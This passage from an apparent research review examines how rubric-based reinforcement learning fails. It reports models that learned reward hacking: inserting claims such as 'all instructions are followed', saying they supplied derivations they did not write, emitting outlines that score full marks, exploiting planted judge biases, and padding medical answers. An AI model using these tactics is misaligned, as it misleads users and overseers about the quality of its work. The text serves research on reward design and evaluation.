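Experiments on mathematics support this. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a standard test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B was less robust and collapsed when 30% were reversed.

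Errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more damage. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced accuracy on arithmetic problems from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error.

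A rubric judge rarely credits an unmet criterion just because the response contains a particular word. But if the judge tends to accept a mention of the topic in place of the claim, a model can learn to mention more topics. A fixed rubric makes this easier because, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, a criterion rewarded the same way at every step is a stable target for shortcuts.

### Answers that praise themselves

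He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Early in their experiments, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into giving high scores.

In one test by He and colleagues, the prompt asked for an invitation to a child's dragon-themed party with only five exclamation points. A model trained with an off-the-shelf judge wrote the invitation, added a confused count of its exclamation points, and then produced one "final" version after another. The researchers also trained a judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 (where 1 is perfect). The model trained with that judge wrote a single clean invitation without text defending its compliance, but it used ten exclamation points instead of five.

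The researchers also added two criteria to every rubric. One required an answer free of oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other required a complete final sentence. They report that these criteria fully solved the problem, but their evidence is a qualitative comparison of answers, not a count of how often the remarks appeared.

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first had a small model imitate answers from a larger one that could see the rubric. They then trained the small model on rubric scores for science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. After 600 steps of rubric training, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the model claimed that its answer contained the full derivation and was at least 7,000 words long, but it supplied no derivation. That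 answer received a perfect score, while another model's answer with actual formulas received 0.648.

The same judge then regraded the flagged answers, with instructions to ignore such claims and quote supporting text for each content criterion. The average score for all the answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Almost all of the drop came from the judge's new verdicts, and checking the quotations lowered the score only slightly. So the judge could often tell that the content was missing once it was instructed to consider that possibility.

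Before this correction, all eight of the model's answers got full rubric marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the algorithm had no difference in rubric score to learn from on those prompts.

Telling the larger model to write a complete answer, without asking it to maximize the score, led the small model to a different trick, writing outlines of answers. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote instructions such as "Provide a quantitative example" and received 30 out of 30 points. A search for such outlines flagged 42.6% of its answers late in training, and regrading them cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

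Another version of the small model rarely claimed success, although it was trained with the same judge and rubrics. It had learned to match the larger model's word-by-word probabilities while writing its own answers, instead of copying finished ones. After rubric training, the keyword search flagged only 1.7% of its answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the copied answers had contained some claims of success, which training then reinforced. They note that regrading barely changed this version's score, but they regraded only the flagged answers, so the small change is weak evidence that its answers were sound.

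### Planting a bias on purpose

In ordinary training runs, a judge has many biases at once, and nobody knows exactly when a model starts to exploit one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, an environment that avoids both problems. One judge scores the answer against the rubric. A second judge looks only for a planted feature and adds 0.5 to the score when it finds that feature. The model trains on the total, while the researchers track the two parts separately.

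They planted four biases, in favor of particular words, a rigid three-part format, warm closing phrases and self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus while its rubric score stalled or fell:

| Task | Planted bias | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio |
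|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Closing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio describes the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It is above 1 if the planted feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones, and below 1 if it was less common. Within each task, exploitation began sooner when the ratio was higher. The researchers argue that this happens because ordinary training encourages a feature that tends to accompany good work, so the model comes across the bonus early.

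Six runs are few, and there is another possible explanation. A model can only be rewarded for a feature that it sometimes produces, and self-praise may have been rare at first. The researchers suggest rarity as the reason two biases went unexploited. This explanation also fits the arithmetic experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey, where the damage depended on how often the model produced the trigger at the start and how much reward the trigger earned.

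Once the model began to exploit a bias, the behavior usually spread quickly. In five of the six runs, the share of answers with the planted feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format, which was hard for the model to produce. When asked for it directly, the model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

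The damage carried over to separate tests. Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a planted bias toward self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Some of the affected models still lost little or nothing on Arena-Hard, which doesn't use rubrics. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge also rewarded some of the same habits, so comparing whole answers doesn't always expose them.

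CHERRL shows that a small model can find and exploit a judge's bias, but not how often this happens with real judges. A bonus of 0.5 is large and consistent, whereas natural biases are probably weaker and overlap. The model still found the biases in the same order when the bonus was 0.3 or 1.0.

### A signal for when to stop training

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper test, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. It measures how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble those it would write if it were shown the rubric.

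At each checkpoint, the model writes ten answers to each test prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the model finds those same answers with the rubric and without it:

Gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

The averages are per token (a word or part of a word). If a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is ln 0.40 − ln 0.50, or −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.46, the gap shrinks to −0.08. A gap near zero means the model writes much the same way whether or not it can see the rubric.

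This works because answers written with the rubric in view set a high standard. Even before training, the panel scored such answers in medicine at 0.75, about twice the best score the weak-judge model reached without seeing the rubric. A model moves toward these answers if it learns to meet the criteria, but not necessarily if it learns to exploit a judge's leniency.

In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap stopped closing partway through training with the weak judge but kept closing to the end with the strong judge. In every run, it was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Longer answers don't explain the pattern, since answers grew more in the weak-judge runs, where the gap closed less.

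The practical benefit was modest in these runs. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's best point would have given up at most 0.13% in panel score across the three model sizes, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping when the training judge's score peaked.

The gap also can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it is measured against answers written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until training ended, yet judges that did not see the rubric mostly preferred the untrained model's answers.

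## When the list leaves out what matters

The judges preferred the untrained model even though both the training judge and the stricter panel found that the trained model met more of the criteria. An answer that meets more criteria is not necessarily better if the rubric deducts no points for the faults that come with meeting them.

### The same judges, with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained Qwen2.5-7B with the version that had finished medical training under the strong judge. Both models answered 500 medical prompts, and the three panel members compared the answers twice. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. A majority of the panel picked a winner both times on 432 prompts, and on 304 of those it chose the trained model when given the rubric and the untrained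 model otherwise.

In the comparison without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

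The "rubric-free" judges did not see the criteria for each prompt, but they were still told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. These instructions favored the untrained model, whose answers were about a third as long. The correctness scale also counted errors, with a 7 for none and a 1 for five or more, so a long answer could get a lower rating than a short one even if the same share of its claims were true. Neutral instructions might have produced a smaller reversal. Each of the three judges preferred the untrained model on 68% to 73% of prompts, so the result doesn't depend on any one judge. However, Mahmoud and colleagues did not have physicians compare the answers.

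A stronger training judge cut the fall in overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four-fifths in science. Even so, the science model trained with the stronger judge won only 37.6% of its rubric-free comparisons with the untrained model.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the comparison with a newer model, Qwen3-4B, and two judges from different companies. In medicine, the judges again preferred the untrained model, one in 65.7% of comparisons and the other in 93.6%. They almost always preferred the trained model in writing and usually preferred it in dialogue. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of comparisons and the other in 1.2%. Training on rubrics therefore doesn't always make answers worse. The judges' disagreement in science also suggests that judging without a rubric can be unreliable too.

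### What is easy to list

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the trouble lies in what rubrics reward. An answer meets a presence criterion by including something, such as a list of warning signs, and an absence criterion by avoiding something, such as a false claim. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from the 500 prompts into types, and the panel's verdicts showed how often answers met each type:

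| What the criterion checks | Type | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | Presence | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | Presence | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | Presence | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | Presence | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | Presence | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
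| No forbidden content | Absence | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No false statements | Absence | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, absence criteria carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither type. Over training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer without knowing anything about the patient.

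The imbalance arises because it is much easier to list what a good answer should include than what it should avoid. An answer to the parent whose child has a cold could invent a dose, frighten the parent for no reason, bury the warning signs under advice about vitamins, or go wrong in some way the rubric's writer never imagined. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. An answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia gets full marks if the rubric checks only the name.

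*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a more serious example. The researchers took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and added a recommendation for a high-risk test that the patient did not need. The average reward rose by 0.3 points, which is less than the change of about one point from rewording an answer. The answers lost no points for recommending the test because no criterion prohibited it.

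A rubric can include a catch-all, such as a requirement that the answer contain no medically incorrect statements. This covers errors that nobody foresaw, but the judge has to know which statements are wrong without a specific criterion to help. With a yes/no verdict, errors after the first also carry no further penalty. The untrained model met such criteria only 36.2% of the time, so in most of its answers these criteria did not penalize additional false claims.

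The trained model's answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. When Mahmoud and colleagues tracked answers to the same prompts through training, they found that answers meeting more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were incorrect had almost no relationship with presence criteria (−0.01). This suggests that the answers contained more errors mainly because they made more claims, rather than because each claim was less reliable. The additional errors still matter, because a patient may act on any one of them.

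All this evidence is correlational. The obvious test would be to train a model on the same prompts with more weight on absence criteria, but nobody in the study did this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the damage largely to adding up points, since changing that step alone recovered part of the loss.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the analysis on HealthBench, where absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, and found a weaker reversal. The rubric-free overall rating fell by only 0.24, and the panel's majority switched from the trained model to the untrained one on 33% of prompts with a clear winner, compared with 70% before. They consider this consistent with HealthBench's better balance, but the balance can't explain why the answers themselves held up better, because the model had trained on the other, presence-heavy rubrics and never saw HealthBench's. A more likely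 reason is that its answers to HealthBench questions grew less, from 2,067 characters to 3,444.

### Criteria that nobody asked for

Adding criteria to an incomplete rubric can introduce wrong ones. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and had experts write a short list of yes/no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. They compared these lists with ones that language models had written using five published methods. Depending on the method, the generated lists contained 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing on the experts' lists.

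An unmatched item isn't necessarily a bad one, but the generated lists were much less useful than the experts' lists. DeepSeek-v3.2 picked the better answer in 57.8% of pairs with a list it had written itself and in 84.9% with the experts' list. All seven judges in this comparison improved by 22 to 28 percentage points with the experts' lists. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers, because the researchers chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted.

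Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, examined the effects of unneeded criteria more closely. Their main test used reports on the security of an organization's cloud computing account. They invented 12 accounts, planted two weaknesses in each, and prepared 24 correct reports and 48 flawed ones. A flawed report might miss a weakness, invent one, or exaggerate the harm. Because the researchers had introduced the flaws themselves, they knew which reports deserved to pass.

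A judge, usually Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded the reports against several rubrics, and a report passed only if it met every criterion. Of the correct reports, 95.8% passed with six criteria per account written by a researcher, but only 4.2% passed with twelve written by Claude Opus 5.5. No flawed report passed with either list. Across all the rubrics, the pass rate for correct reports ranged from about 2%, with the first eight of the generated criteria, to 100%, with no criteria. Without criteria, the judge also passed every report that had missed a weakness.

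Changing the judge made little difference. With Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus as the judge, 23 or all 24 of the correct reports passed under the handwritten criteria (95.8% to 100%), and one or none passed under the generated criteria (0% to 4.2%).

One of the invented accounts has payroll files that anyone on the internet can read. A correct report named the exposed files and noted that nobody was logging access to them. The report failed a generated rubric because it didn't mention missing logs on a second account or missing locks against accidental deletion, and didn't recommend that the organization turn off public access. The recommendation is sensible, but the task was only to report weaknesses.

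A few such criteria are enough to fail nearly every report if a report has to meet them all. Even ten criteria that each wrongly fail only 5% of correct reports would together pass about 60% of them (0.95¹⁰), assuming independent errors. When Asgari and colleagues let reports miss one criterion, the pass rate for one generated rubric rose from 5.6% to 69.4%. In training, where developers usually add up points, a needless criterion instead rewards the model for including material that the user didn't want.

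The comparison between the handwritten and generated lists is somewhat unfair. The person who wrote the handwritten list knew which weaknesses the researchers had planted. Opus was given only a description of each account and instructions to fail incomplete reports, so it had to guess what counted as complete. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a judge won't correct a mistaken standard than that language models write bad rubrics.

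It also doesn't show that the choice of judge hardly matters in general, because all three judges were Claude models applying concrete criteria. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B differed greatly as training judges, and even the Claude models disagreed when they had only a vague scale. When a report had to earn 5 out of 5 for groundedness, completeness and actionability, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%.

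Asgari and colleagues found the same fault in a test with human labels, where the judge decided whether an answer or summary was faithful to its source. Without criteria, the judge passed 80.6% of the texts that people had labeled faithful. With ten generated criteria it passed only 41.2%, while the share of unfaithful texts it caught rose from 88.1% to 95.0%. One criterion forbade conclusions that went beyond what the source directly supported, and the judge failed more than half of the 40 faithful answers to questions on it. Combining several passages into an answer usually takes a little inference, which the human annotators had accepted. This was an absence criterion, so adding prohibitions to correct the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues describe could also make a rubric reject good answers.

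### Why a high accuracy can hide the fault

A developer who tested the generated security rubric might never notice the problem. People who build test sets for judges often take good answers and plant defects in them, so most of the answers in the set are flawed. A rubric that fails every answer would be right on most of them.

Asgari and colleagues illustrate this with a larger set of 108 reports. The last two columns show the accuracy that each rubric would have if half or nine-tenths of the reports were flawed:

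| Rubric | Correct reports passed | Flawed reports caught | Accuracy, 50% flawed | Accuracy, 90% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 97.2% | 83.3% | 90% | 85% |
| Generated | 5.6% | 98.6% | 52% | 89% |

The generated rubric scores 89% because 90% of the reports are flawed, and it fails 98.6% of those. It passes only 5.6% of the correct reports, but there are so few of them that this lowers the score by less than ten points. On the balanced set, the same rubric is hardly better than chance. Reporting the two rates separately makes this failure visible.

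Even a careful person's list of criteria covers only the mistakes that person thought of. The larger set includes 12 reports that leave out a real danger the handwritten rubric's author had not known about, and the rubric passed all 12.

### Requests that no honest answer can satisfy

Rubrics that restate the user's request have worked well in training, but some requests are based on a mistake. One user in RubricBench asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The experts' list required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The generated list checked the arithmetic instead. With the generated list, the judge rejected an answer that asked for the rate and accepted one that made up a 3% rate.

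Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 169 tasks of this kind for *ImpossibleRubrics*. Each has a small set of documents and a question the documents can't settle, so an honest answer has to say so. The researchers also wrote a certificate for each task, listing the claims an answer may and may not make. The language model writing the rubric sees the question and documents but not the certificate.

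One task asks for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, stated as a single percentage without hedging. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave 15 points for stating one percentage, 15 for using no language of uncertainty, and 20 for answering 0.0% on prevention, on the grounds that no trial existed. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents gave no basis for a number scored 36. A lack of trials doesn't show that a drug never works, so even a judge that applied this rubric perfectly would reward the false answer.

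To measure how often this happens, Qin and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and write an answer designed to score well. They counted the rubric as exploited if that answer broke the certificate's rules and scored at least as high as the honest answer. Rubrics from eleven models were exploited on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks. On 45 hard tasks, which the researchers had picked because earlier rubrics failed on them, the rate was 36% to 98%. Rubrics written from the certificates were never exploited on the hard tasks, but that result is close to guaranteed because the researchers used the same certificates to judge which answers were dishonest.

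These figures show how often a rubric can be exploited, not how often a model would learn to exploit it in training. A model in training doesn't see the rubric and would have to come across the rewarded answer by chance. Whether a rubric can be exploited also depends partly on luck in how it is written. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, 27 tasks had some rubrics that the attacker could exploit and others that it couldn't.

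Telling the rubric's writer to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. On the hard tasks, the exploitation rate fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5, though the first two changes could easily be due to chance. Qin and colleagues didn't check whether the new rubrics also rewarded refusals on questions that do have an answer.

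The rates depend heavily on which model decides whether an answer broke the rules. For one set of 45 rubrics and answers, Claude Opus 5 flagged 33.3% as exploited, Gemini-3.8-flash 66.7% and GPT-5.6-sol 75.6%. Opus 5 also produced the 8% to 26% figures, so those may be too low. The other two models flagged every case that Opus 5 did, but all three worked from the same certificates, so any mistakes in the certificates could affect all three.

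## How adding up points lets easy criteria offset a missed critical one

When a rubric adds up points, those for easy criteria can make up for missing an important one, an effect called compensation. The worse answer can then get the higher score even if the rubric contains every criterion that matters and the judge applies each one correctly, because the fault is in the formula that combines the verdicts.

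Suppose someone tells a chatbot about sudden chest pain spreading to the left arm. The rubric has ten criteria of equal weight: four on urgency, three on tests and three on general advice. The most important urgency criterion is telling the person to call an ambulance. Answer A meets all four urgency criteria and nothing else. Answer B never mentions an ambulance but meets the other three urgency criteria, two on tests and all three on advice.

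| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency criteria met (of 4) | 4 | 3 |
| Test criteria met (of 3) | 0 | 2 |
| Advice criteria met (of 3) | 0 | 3 |
| Score if all points count | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Score if only complete groups count | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Adding up the points gives B twice A's score, although only A tells the person to call for help. If a group of criteria counts only when an answer meets all of them, A earns 0.4 for urgency and B earns 0.3 for advice.

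Weighting the ambulance criterion more heavily could also put A ahead, but only if it had more than five times the weight of each other criterion. Grouping doesn't fully solve the problem either, because B would score 0.6 and beat A again if it met the third criterion on tests.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests checking for compensation by calculating how much of the score an answer keeps if it fails one essential requirement and meets all the others. An answer that omitted only the ambulance would keep 0.9 when points are summed and 0.6 when criteria are grouped.

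Real answers often miss a critical criterion while meeting many of the lesser ones. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested 16 models on 223 professional tasks in which the obvious reading of the situation is wrong. One task is to write a performance improvement plan for an engineer who once sued a former employer and is the only person in charge of three critical systems. The plan has to hold up as legal evidence, but every leading model wrote an ordinary coaching document. An answer scores zero if it fails any of five mandatory criteria. Otherwise it gets 0.40, plus up to 0.60 for ten criteria on depth and polish. The best model passed the mandatory criteria on only 27.9% of tasks. Answers that scored zero still met about half of the other ten criteria, which would have earned them about 0.30 without the zero rule.

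Adding up points is better suited to rubrics with no critical criterion. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that an answer meeting more criteria should rank higher, which would put B first. They also show that equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. Their judge scores its confidence that an answer meets each criterion. If answers that meet one criterion typically score 30 points higher on it than answers that miss it, and the difference for another criterion is 10 points, the first has three times the effect on the total. Equalizing these differences made one judge's rankings worse, partly because stretching a small difference also magnifies the noise in the scores.

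### Training a model on the sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested what happens when a model trains on such a sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from RubricHub and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge its answers against two sets of HealthBench criteria. They called the score on the criteria specific to each conversation "coverage" and the score on the physicians' consensus criteria "appropriateness", because the consensus criteria test whether an answer gets the decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly. They did not train the model on the consensus criteria.

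Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. For the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's runs and saved checkpoints, appropriateness had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

One HealthBench user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that conversation. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it could distract the parent from seeking care.

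The direction of the change is better established than its size. With GPT-5.6-luna as the judge, the score also fell sharply, from 33.7 to 14.4, but it fell only 8.2 points with Doubao-lite, a model related to the judge used in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians on the consensus criteria was 0.62, slightly below the average physician's 0.65.

### Testing the reward before training

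The researchers argue that adding up points gives a model no incentive to meet hard criteria. A correct decision about urgency might earn only as many points as a reminder to drink water, which a model can add to almost any answer.

Adding a needless high-risk test was one of several edits they used to check this without training anything. They compared the sum with two alternatives. One kept the criteria word for word but put them in groups that counted only when complete. The other was ProRubric, the researchers' own method, which also rewrites each group. The changes in reward are in points out of 100:

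| Edit | Sum | Grouped, same wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the points were added up, a model could leave out the key recommendation, name one more item and get a higher score. Grouping the criteria removed the reward for naming items.

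Grouping the criteria hardly changed how much scores fell when the key recommendation was removed, which fits poorly with the researchers' view that grouping protects the critical decision. One likely reason is that the untrained model's answers already failed most groups, and removing the recommendation could not lower the score of a group that had already failed. In these answers, grouping seems to have worked mainly by removing the reward for filler.

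### How the grouped reward works

ProRubric uses a language model to sort each prompt's criteria, usually 20 to 30 of them, into two to five groups that follow the stages of handling a case, such as ruling out emergencies and ordering tests. The reward is

R = (W₁C₁ + W₂C₂ + … + WₘCₘ) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₘ)

Here m is the number of groups and Wₖ is the total weight of the criteria in group k. Cₖ is 1 if the answer meets every criterion in group k and 0 otherwise.

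This changes how much a model gains by getting better at a single criterion. Under a sum, the gain is the criterion's share of the total weight, whatever else the answer contains. With groups, and assuming that the model meets each criterion independently of the others, the gain for criterion i in group k is

Wₖ / (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₘ) × the product of the probabilities of meeting the other criteria in group k

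In the chest pain example, meeting any criterion adds 0.10 to the summed score. With groups, the gain from mentioning the ambulance depends on how often the model meets the other three urgency criteria. If it meets each 90% of the time, the gain is 0.4 × 0.9³, or 0.29. If it meets each only half the time, the gain is 0.4 × 0.5³, or 0.05. Compared with the sum, grouping therefore strengthens the incentive to finish a nearly complete group but weakens the incentive to start on a hard one.

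Each rewritten group also ends with a failure clause, which describes a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the answer fail the whole group. Nothing else in the group can offset that failure, whereas a model can offset a deduction by adding more material when points are added up.

For a prompt from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric combined 32 criteria into four groups: recognizing the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer fails the emergency group if it doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation or doesn't tell the person to avoid eating and drinking. An answer that sent the person straight to a hospital but left out the advice on eating and drinking would therefore earn none of the 59 points. The other groups can also still offset a failure in the emergency group, since an answer that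 met all three would keep 174 of 233 points, or 75%.

### What restored appropriateness and what did not

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with many versions of the reward. All the results are averages of three runs, except those for the untrained model:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
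| Sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Grouped, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score, same criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost, and grouping the criteria while keeping their original wording recovered 8.9. Giving partial credit for each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing scoring, as did having the judge give one overall score with the criteria in view. In all of these versions, no single criterion earned points on its own.

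ProRubric's answers still averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. The researchers attribute the remaining loss to adding up points across groups, which still rewards extra material.

The controls rule out some alternative explanations better than others. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but didn't restore appropriateness. The answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. The reweighted rubric tripled the weight of critical criteria and removed points for formatting and duplicates. In the chest pain example, tripling the weight of the ambulance criterion would still leave B ahead, so this control doesn't rule out that larger weights could help.

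A KL penalty discourages a model from moving far from its original behavior. Under the sum, the strongest penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness but removed most of the gain in coverage. A weaker penalty worked better with ProRubric, giving 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the sum with the same penalty.

The study controlled for the choice of judge only in evaluation, where GPT-5.6-luna ranked the trained models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The training judge was always Doubao-mini. Doubao-lite credited many physician criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected, and these disagreements rose from 27.5% of criteria before training to about 45% afterward. The researchers think the key decision was often still present but buried. However, the same pattern would appear if the model had learned to exploit a lenient judge, and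 the study can't rule that out without a run that uses a stronger training judge.

Another result shows that the training data need not cause the damage. A model trained to imitate RubricHub's published answers, each of which had the highest rubric score out of six, reached 66.3 on appropriateness with about the same coverage as ProRubric. Imitation therefore did better than the new reward in medicine, though it also lowered the model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by 5.7 points.

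### Why medicine fell most and writing improved

To compare subjects, the researchers used four general criteria for appropriateness. They asked whether an answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, leaves out useless or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. They also repeated the editing test in each subject:

| Subject | Change in appropriateness after training on the sum | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested material |
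|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Medical answers could earn points by merely naming items or by adding correct, relevant material that nobody had asked for. Science criteria often require actual work, such as deriving the energy at which a reaction becomes possible, so naming items earned nothing. Adding material still earned points, and the science answers became more complete but less focused.

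This doesn't explain why added material earned more in writing than in science or dialogue. The researchers suggest that models may weave new material into a piece of writing instead of adding it at the end. But in their follow-up test, the placement of additions of the same size made little difference. Writing also started with the lowest score, 38.9, so it had more room to improve, and added material may make a story better but not a reply to a worried parent. The rubrics differed as well, with about 7.5 criteria per question in science and 27 to 32 in the other subjects. Four subjects are too few to separate the effect of the task from that of its rubric.

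### Aggregation or missing criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues blamed a similar decline on missing criteria. But all of their training runs combined criteria by adding up points, and none included the missing criteria. Their experiment can therefore separate a judge's mistakes from a fault in the reward as a whole, but it can't show whether that fault comes from missing criteria or from the way the points are combined.

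*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* isolates the effect of aggregation more cleanly, because one version of the reward kept the criteria word for word and changed only how they counted toward the score. The improvement from 26.0 to 34.9 is good evidence that aggregation caused part of the damage in medicine. ProRubric is a less clean test because its failure clauses add requirements to the original rubric.

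But the paper's claim that the medical criteria "are not to blame" goes too far. In a further experiment, the researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose under every rule:

| Reward | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
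| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

When criterion scores were still summed, adding one missing criterion recovered 8.2 points, nearly as much as the 8.9 from grouping the original criteria. Combining the added criterion with ProRubric recovered 17.1 of the 28.1 points lost. The experiments therefore support both explanations, and fixing one problem didn't make the other unimportant.

The added criterion may make missing criteria look more important than they are, because it nearly duplicates the physicians' criteria that measured the result and carried as much weight as an average ProRubric group. The training judge also applied it poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of untrained answers that had failed this criterion and found 52% of the failures unwarranted.

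In science, by contrast, grouping the criteria, which changes only how the verdicts are combined, recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost. ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5.

### Credit that depends on another criterion

Some criteria matter only if an answer meets another one. An answer shouldn't earn much for using evidence if its facts are wrong, and it shouldn't lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer if it gives no medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, represent these links as a graph and use it to reduce credit or penalties that don't apply. For a criterion with one prerequisite, the adjusted score is

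q = p × (r + (1 − r) × λ)

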